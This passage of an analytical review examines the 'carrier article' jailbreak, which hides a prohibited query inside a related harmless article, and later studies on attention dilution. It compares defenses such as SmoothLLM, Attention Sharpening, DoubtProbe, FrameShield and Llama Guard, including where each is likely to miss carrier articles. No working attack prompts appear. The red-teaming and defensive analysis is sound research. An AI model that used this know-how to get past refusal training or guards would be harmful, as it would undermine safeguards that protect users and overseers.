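Removing a part also shortens the prompt, and the earlier experiments had shown that length affects success. A fairer test would replace the missing part with neutral text of the same length. The ablation also doesn't include sending the plain query 50 times with neither part. Without that baseline, the context's success on 92 goals with GPT-3.5 could mean that the context is a powerful jailbreak, or that repeated attempts are enough for many of these goals on this model.

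The ablation considerably weakens the original idea of the carrier article. The article alone, which was the whole method in 2024, reached only 5 goals on GPT-4 and 8 on Llama-2, the two models hardest to jailbreak. The article needed a plausible setting, the kind of framing the 2024 version had tried to do without.

The GPT-4 results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the 56.38% in 2024 is a prompt success rate and the 50% in 2025 is an attack success rate. The requests, the judge and the text around the query also changed.

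The ablation without the query context is the closest match to the 2024 method, but its success rate was much lower. If the jailbreak worked on GPT-4 for only 5 of 100 goals, at most 5% of the prompts can have succeeded, compared with 56.38% in 2024. The gap remains when counting goals instead of prompts, since the 2024 prompts succeeded at least once on all four requests. If each request had a 5% chance of success, all four would succeed about six times in a million.

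Something other than luck must therefore have changed. The 100 goals may be harder, although the request GPT-4 Turbo resisted best in 2024 was the fairly mild one about insults. The judge may have been stricter than the people were. OpenAI may also have changed the model, or the two tests may have used different versions, since the revision also labels the older GPT-4 Turbo results "GPT-4". Rerunning the four original requests under the 2025 setup would have shown whether the goals were responsible.

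## 2025 and 2026: tests of the attention explanation and of defenses

Wang and colleagues did not measure attention, so it remained open whether a model's attention shifts away from a prohibited query when a jailbreak works. Four studies published between July 2025 and October 2026 are relevant to this question, though all of them used other jailbreaks. Two measured attention, and the other two measured only effects that attention might explain.

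### Does attention leave the request?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, added up the softmax weights on the words of a harmful request when the model picks the first token of its reply. They divided this total by the total for the same request sent alone, so a ratio of 1 means the added text took no attention away. They did this for every attention head in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

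Under GCG, the attack that appends an optimized string, the median ratio on Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The string had the same length at both points, so extra tokens can't explain the further drop. The optimized tokens must have scored higher relative to those of the request, which supports the idea that some added text receives more weight than other text of equal length. However, a GCG string is mostly gibberish, so its higher scores can't be due to closeness of topic.

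Hu and colleagues also took successful prompts and replaced part of the added text with a placeholder letter. The more of the text they left intact, the more often the jailbreak succeeded and the less attention the request received. This held for GCG, for a jailbreak that fills the prompt with example dialogues, and for AutoDAN, whose fluent prompts are the closest of the three to a carrier article. But replacing the text removes its meaning as well as the attention it draws, and either change could make the model refuse again. A better test would lower attention to the request by the same amount with text that gives the model no reason to comply, then count the refusals.

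Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, went further and intervened in the model. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and did most of their internal measurements on Qwen3-14B. To measure refusal, they first took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, which gives a direction in activation space. Removing that direction raised the share of harmful instructions the model followed from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless instructions followed from 94% to 1%. Activity along this direction is therefore a reasonable measure of how strongly the model tends to refuse.

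They then varied the amount of harmless reasoning between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal in the later layers weakened for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the harmful part of the prompt also received less attention relative to the harmless part, mainly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

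Softmax dilution alone can't explain that last result, because it shrinks all the earlier weights by the same proportion and so leaves this ratio unchanged. Since the ratio fell, the model must have scored the harmful words lower relative to the harmless ones, for some reason other than the length of the context.

Zhao and colleagues next picked the 60 heads whose relative attention to the request fell most consistently with length, and switched some of them off (six at a time in the published plots). This weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than later ones. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies for the softmax argument's assumption that refusal depends on particular sets of attention weights. The evidence is limited because switching off a head removes everything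 the head does, not only its attention to the request, and because the researchers measured an internal signal instead of counting harmful answers.

The behavioral evidence on reasoning length is mixed. Another reasoning model, s1-32B, complied with harmful instructions 27% of the time when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% at its natural length and 80% when they encouraged longer reasoning. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72%, 76% and 68% of the time at minimal, low and high reasoning effort. These rates show no trend, although the effort setting may not control length closely.

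A carrier article is a much smaller disturbance. It has perhaps ten sentences, or a couple of hundred tokens, and the model only reads it, whereas the shortest reasoning that Zhao and colleagues examined was several times longer and the model wrote it itself. A query can in principle keep nearly all of a head's attention when there is so little other text, so results at thousands of tokens don't necessarily apply to carrier articles.

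### Related text and its cost to the answer

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later counterpart to Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiment on the effect of topic. On Llama-3.1-8B, long harmless text related to the request weakened the model's safety far more than random HTML did. Shah, Wu and colleagues suggest that related text disperses attention while the model largely ignores unrelated text. Wang and colleagues proposed the same hypothesis, and neither group measured attention. The 2025 comparison is also less controlled, because HTML differs from prose in form as well as topic, whereas Wang and colleagues compared articles with articles. The texts were again far longer than a carrier article, at thousands of tokens.

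Longer related text helped the attack on some models but not all. Success rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral-7B it fell from 58% to 54.5% even though the model refused less often, apparently because the longer text also made it less able to carry out the request. The long carrier articles used in 2024 had a similar effect when they led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to write about something else.

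Tian and Tandon measured this effect for short prompts. A judge model scored how fully each reply carried out the harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B averaged 0.233 for the request alone, 0.106 with one harmless task added and 0.061 with five. Scores declined less for three Qwen models and showed no steady trend for two other models. Because these averages include refusals, Tian and Tandon caution that the decline doesn't prove the successful answers were worse.

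Their prompts differ from carrier articles in two relevant ways. A language model rewrote the request and the added tasks as a single new query, which could lose some of the meaning, whereas a carrier article keeps the query word for word. Their prompts also asked the target model to do the added tasks, while a carrier article only surrounds the query with text to read.

Tian and Tandon also model how added tasks blur the intent of a prompt. They give each task a probability of being harmful and average these to score the whole prompt. A request rated 0.998 combined with three tasks rated near zero scores about 0.25. The averaging is an untested assumption about how a filter might judge a mixed prompt, since they sent every query to the models unfiltered. A filter that scores a prompt by its most harmful task would still return 0.998.

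### Newer models and the missing baseline

Neither version of the carrier article paper tested any defense beyond the target models' own refusal training. The tests described below used other jailbreaks, so any conclusion drawn from them about carrier articles is an inference.

One comparison does bear directly on the 2025 results. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks with a fixed number of queries for each group of similar attacks, and sent the plain requests equally often. They used the same 100 JailbreakBench goals as Wang and colleagues, who had reported no such baseline:

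| Target model | Plain request, 36 tries | Plain request, 80 tries | Carrier article, up to 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 67% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 9% | 9% | 49% |

The two studies used different judges, and probably different settings and model versions, so only large gaps between their results are informative. On Vicuna, repeating the plain request reached more goals than the carrier article did, so the article's 76% is not evidence that it helped. Repetition could account for most of the score on GPT-3.5 but accounts for very little of it on Llama-2, so the Llama-2 result is the best evidence that the carrier article has an effect.

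Luo and Han also tested SequentialBreak, which places a harmful prompt among innocent ones and is the attack in their set most similar to the carrier article. Within 36 tries, it succeeded on 98% of the goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded on none with either model. By then, refusal training evidently worked against well-known personas, but not against every way of surrounding a request with harmless material.

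*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of refusal training in October 2026. Across eight systems with public weights, unsafe replies rose from 11.1% on plain prompts to 18.7% under eleven known attacks. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request. Maple and colleagues left a twelfth attack, based on framing and deception, out of the results because their automated judge couldn't handle it. The query context of a carrier article would probably belong in that category.

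### Three defenses compared on the same prompts

Hu and colleagues compared three defenses on prompts from four jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt (20 in this test), changes random characters in each, and combines the model's replies. Its premise is that an optimized attack string stops working after a few typos. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens that do most to make the model comply, then shrinks the vectors that represent them so they count for less. Attention Sharpening, which Hu and colleagues propose, divides the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. This widens the gaps between scores and concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

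| Defense | Average attack success | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83 |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66 |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 83 |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 81 |

Answer quality is the percentage of 805 ordinary instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. The first row is 100% because the test used only prompts that had already worked. With random sampling, some of those prompts would have failed on a second try even without a defense, so the table may overstate how well all three methods work.

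The averages also combine very different results from different models. Each defense let through 64% to 76% of the prompts on Mistral-7B, but 17% to 28% on Gemma2-9B. The defenses also differ in strictness. Hu and colleagues tried to match the others to the success rate of Attention Sharpening, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tried blocked more attacks and reduced quality more.

They also ran GCG directly against sharpened models, so that the attack could adapt to the defense. Its average success rate fell from 42% without the defense to 23% at the strongest setting. Most of the benefit came from models that were easy to attack without the defense. The success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

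SmoothLLM would probably lose much of its advantage against a carrier article, because an article with a few typos is still readable and on the same topic. Token Highlighter's performance is harder to predict, because the tokens that contribute most to compliance could be in the query context, the article or the query itself.

The softmax example from the 2024 method roughly illustrates the effect of Attention Sharpening. Ten query tokens that score 2 hold about 10% of the attention against 150 article tokens that score 1.5. Dividing all the scores by 0.2 gives 10 and 7.5, which raises the query's share to about 45%. If the article tokens score 2.5 instead, the query starts at about 4% and sharpening lowers its share to about 0.5%. The defense therefore increases attention to the query only when the query tokens already score higher than the article tokens. Hu and colleagues expect sharpening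 to help even when the article tokens score higher, because a model that pays too little attention to the request can't carry it out. By the same reasoning, a carrier article that draws too much attention makes the attack fail, as the longest articles did in 2024.

### Defenses against concealed requests

Three defenses from 2026 target prompts that keep a harmful goal but disguise its presentation.

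*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that extracts a structured outline of a prompt, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. If a disguise scatters the harmful content, some of it should be missing from the rebuilt version, so the defense treats a mismatch as a warning. A separate audit checks the original prompt for harmful intent. The defense blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

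DoubtProbe cut the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5-72B from 23.7% to 3.3% across nine sets of prompts. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% without a defense to 1.9%. Nearly half of the improvement came from one attack, the random-search method that also topped the JailbreakBench comparison. Its success rate fell from 83% to zero. DoubtProbe did worst on manually written prompts that rely on role-play and framing, which still succeeded 12.4% of the time, down from 21.4%.

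The rebuilding check would probably find little in a carrier article, because the query is already whole and an accurate outline would include it. The check would help only if the outline dropped the query as a stray sentence. Detection would depend mostly on the audit, and DoubtProbe performed worst on framing like the query context.

In the same test, SmoothLLM let through only 0.4% of attacks but refused 96% of harmless requests. That refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the results of Hu and colleagues, who used the same 805 ordinary instructions and found that a model defended by SmoothLLM gave the preferred answer to 66% of them. The two setups must have differed a great deal, so the 96% applies to one configuration and not to SmoothLLM in general.

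*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameShield, which checks the model's activations instead of the prompt. A small added network learns to separate what a prompt asks for from how it frames the request, using pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal. FrameShield then records the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any new prompt whose framing is more unusual than would be expected for 95% of harmless prompts.

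The stronger of FrameShield's two versions classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model, while an earlier detector managed 59% to 75%. The threshold implies that FrameShield flags about 5% of harmless prompts, provided they resemble the reference set. That rate would cause problems in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real attack. FrameShield might detect a query context, since much of its training data imitates the frames that PAIR produces. A hypernym article without a query context looks more like text a user pasted in, so FrameShield may not detect it as unusual framing.

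Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, use a separate model to screen each prompt before it reaches the target model. The screening model either blocks the prompt or writes a short risk report, which the target model reads before the prompt. One version makes a single quick assessment. The other is an agent that can call several analysis tools before it decides, and is designed for long prompts in which harmless detail dilutes the harmful intent.

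A jailbreak that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it succeeded against the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking 98% of the time without a defense, 67% with the quick version and 1% with the agent. The agent still let through 54% of attempts using a multi-turn narrative attack. When a different model ran the agent, it did better on some attacks and worse on others. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't measure how often the defenses refuse harmless requests.

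The success rates also don't measure harm, because Xu and colleagues counted any reply that showed no sign of refusal as a success. One attack succeeded 82% of the time on Qwen3-Thinking, but its replies averaged 1.00 for harmfulness on a scale that starts at 1, so blocking them prevented almost no harm. Of the three designs, this defense seems the best suited to a carrier article, provided the first model notices the prohibited sentence, because it names the risk outright and doesn't rely on the target model to find that sentence among many.

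### Classifiers before and after the model

Developers can also run separate classifiers on what goes into a model and what comes out. Luo and Han call these input guards and output guards. Meta's Llama Guard models can serve as either.

Reported results for Llama Guard conflict. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 refused 81% of harmless requests, and Llama Guard 4 about 5%. But when Tian and Tandon ran Llama Guard 3 on 50 harmless language tasks, it assigned the tasks an average probability of harm of only 0.6%. Different kinds of harmless text could explain part of this gap, but the gap and the odd result for SmoothLLM together suggest that Yin and colleagues didn't get the best performance from some of the methods they compared with their own.

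Tian and Tandon also report that Llama Guard 3 gave the 100 JailbreakBench goals an average 97% probability of being harmful when it classified each one alone. A classifier that screened a carrier article one sentence at a time would therefore probably flag most of these requests, however harmless the rest of the text. It would also raise false alarms, since a news report or a novel can easily contain a sentence that looks harmful alone. Hu and colleagues describe a related defense, Erase-Check, which screens a prompt along with shortened versions of it.

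Output guards check the model's reply, which is in plain language for a carrier article, so it matters much less how the prompt hid the request. The hardest cases would be vague or partial answers, which automated judges also misclassify most often.

Luo and Han found no single best defense among the 15 they tested, but well-chosen combinations blocked many attacks with little loss in answer quality. If an input guard and an output guard make independent mistakes and each misses 20% of attacks, only 4% of attacks get past both. If each also refuses 2% of harmless requests, the pair refuses nearly 4%. In practice the mistakes overlap, because developers often train guards on similar data. For a carrier article, an input guard that checks each sentence separately and an output guard that checks only the reply should share fewer mistakes than two guards that both check the whole prompt.
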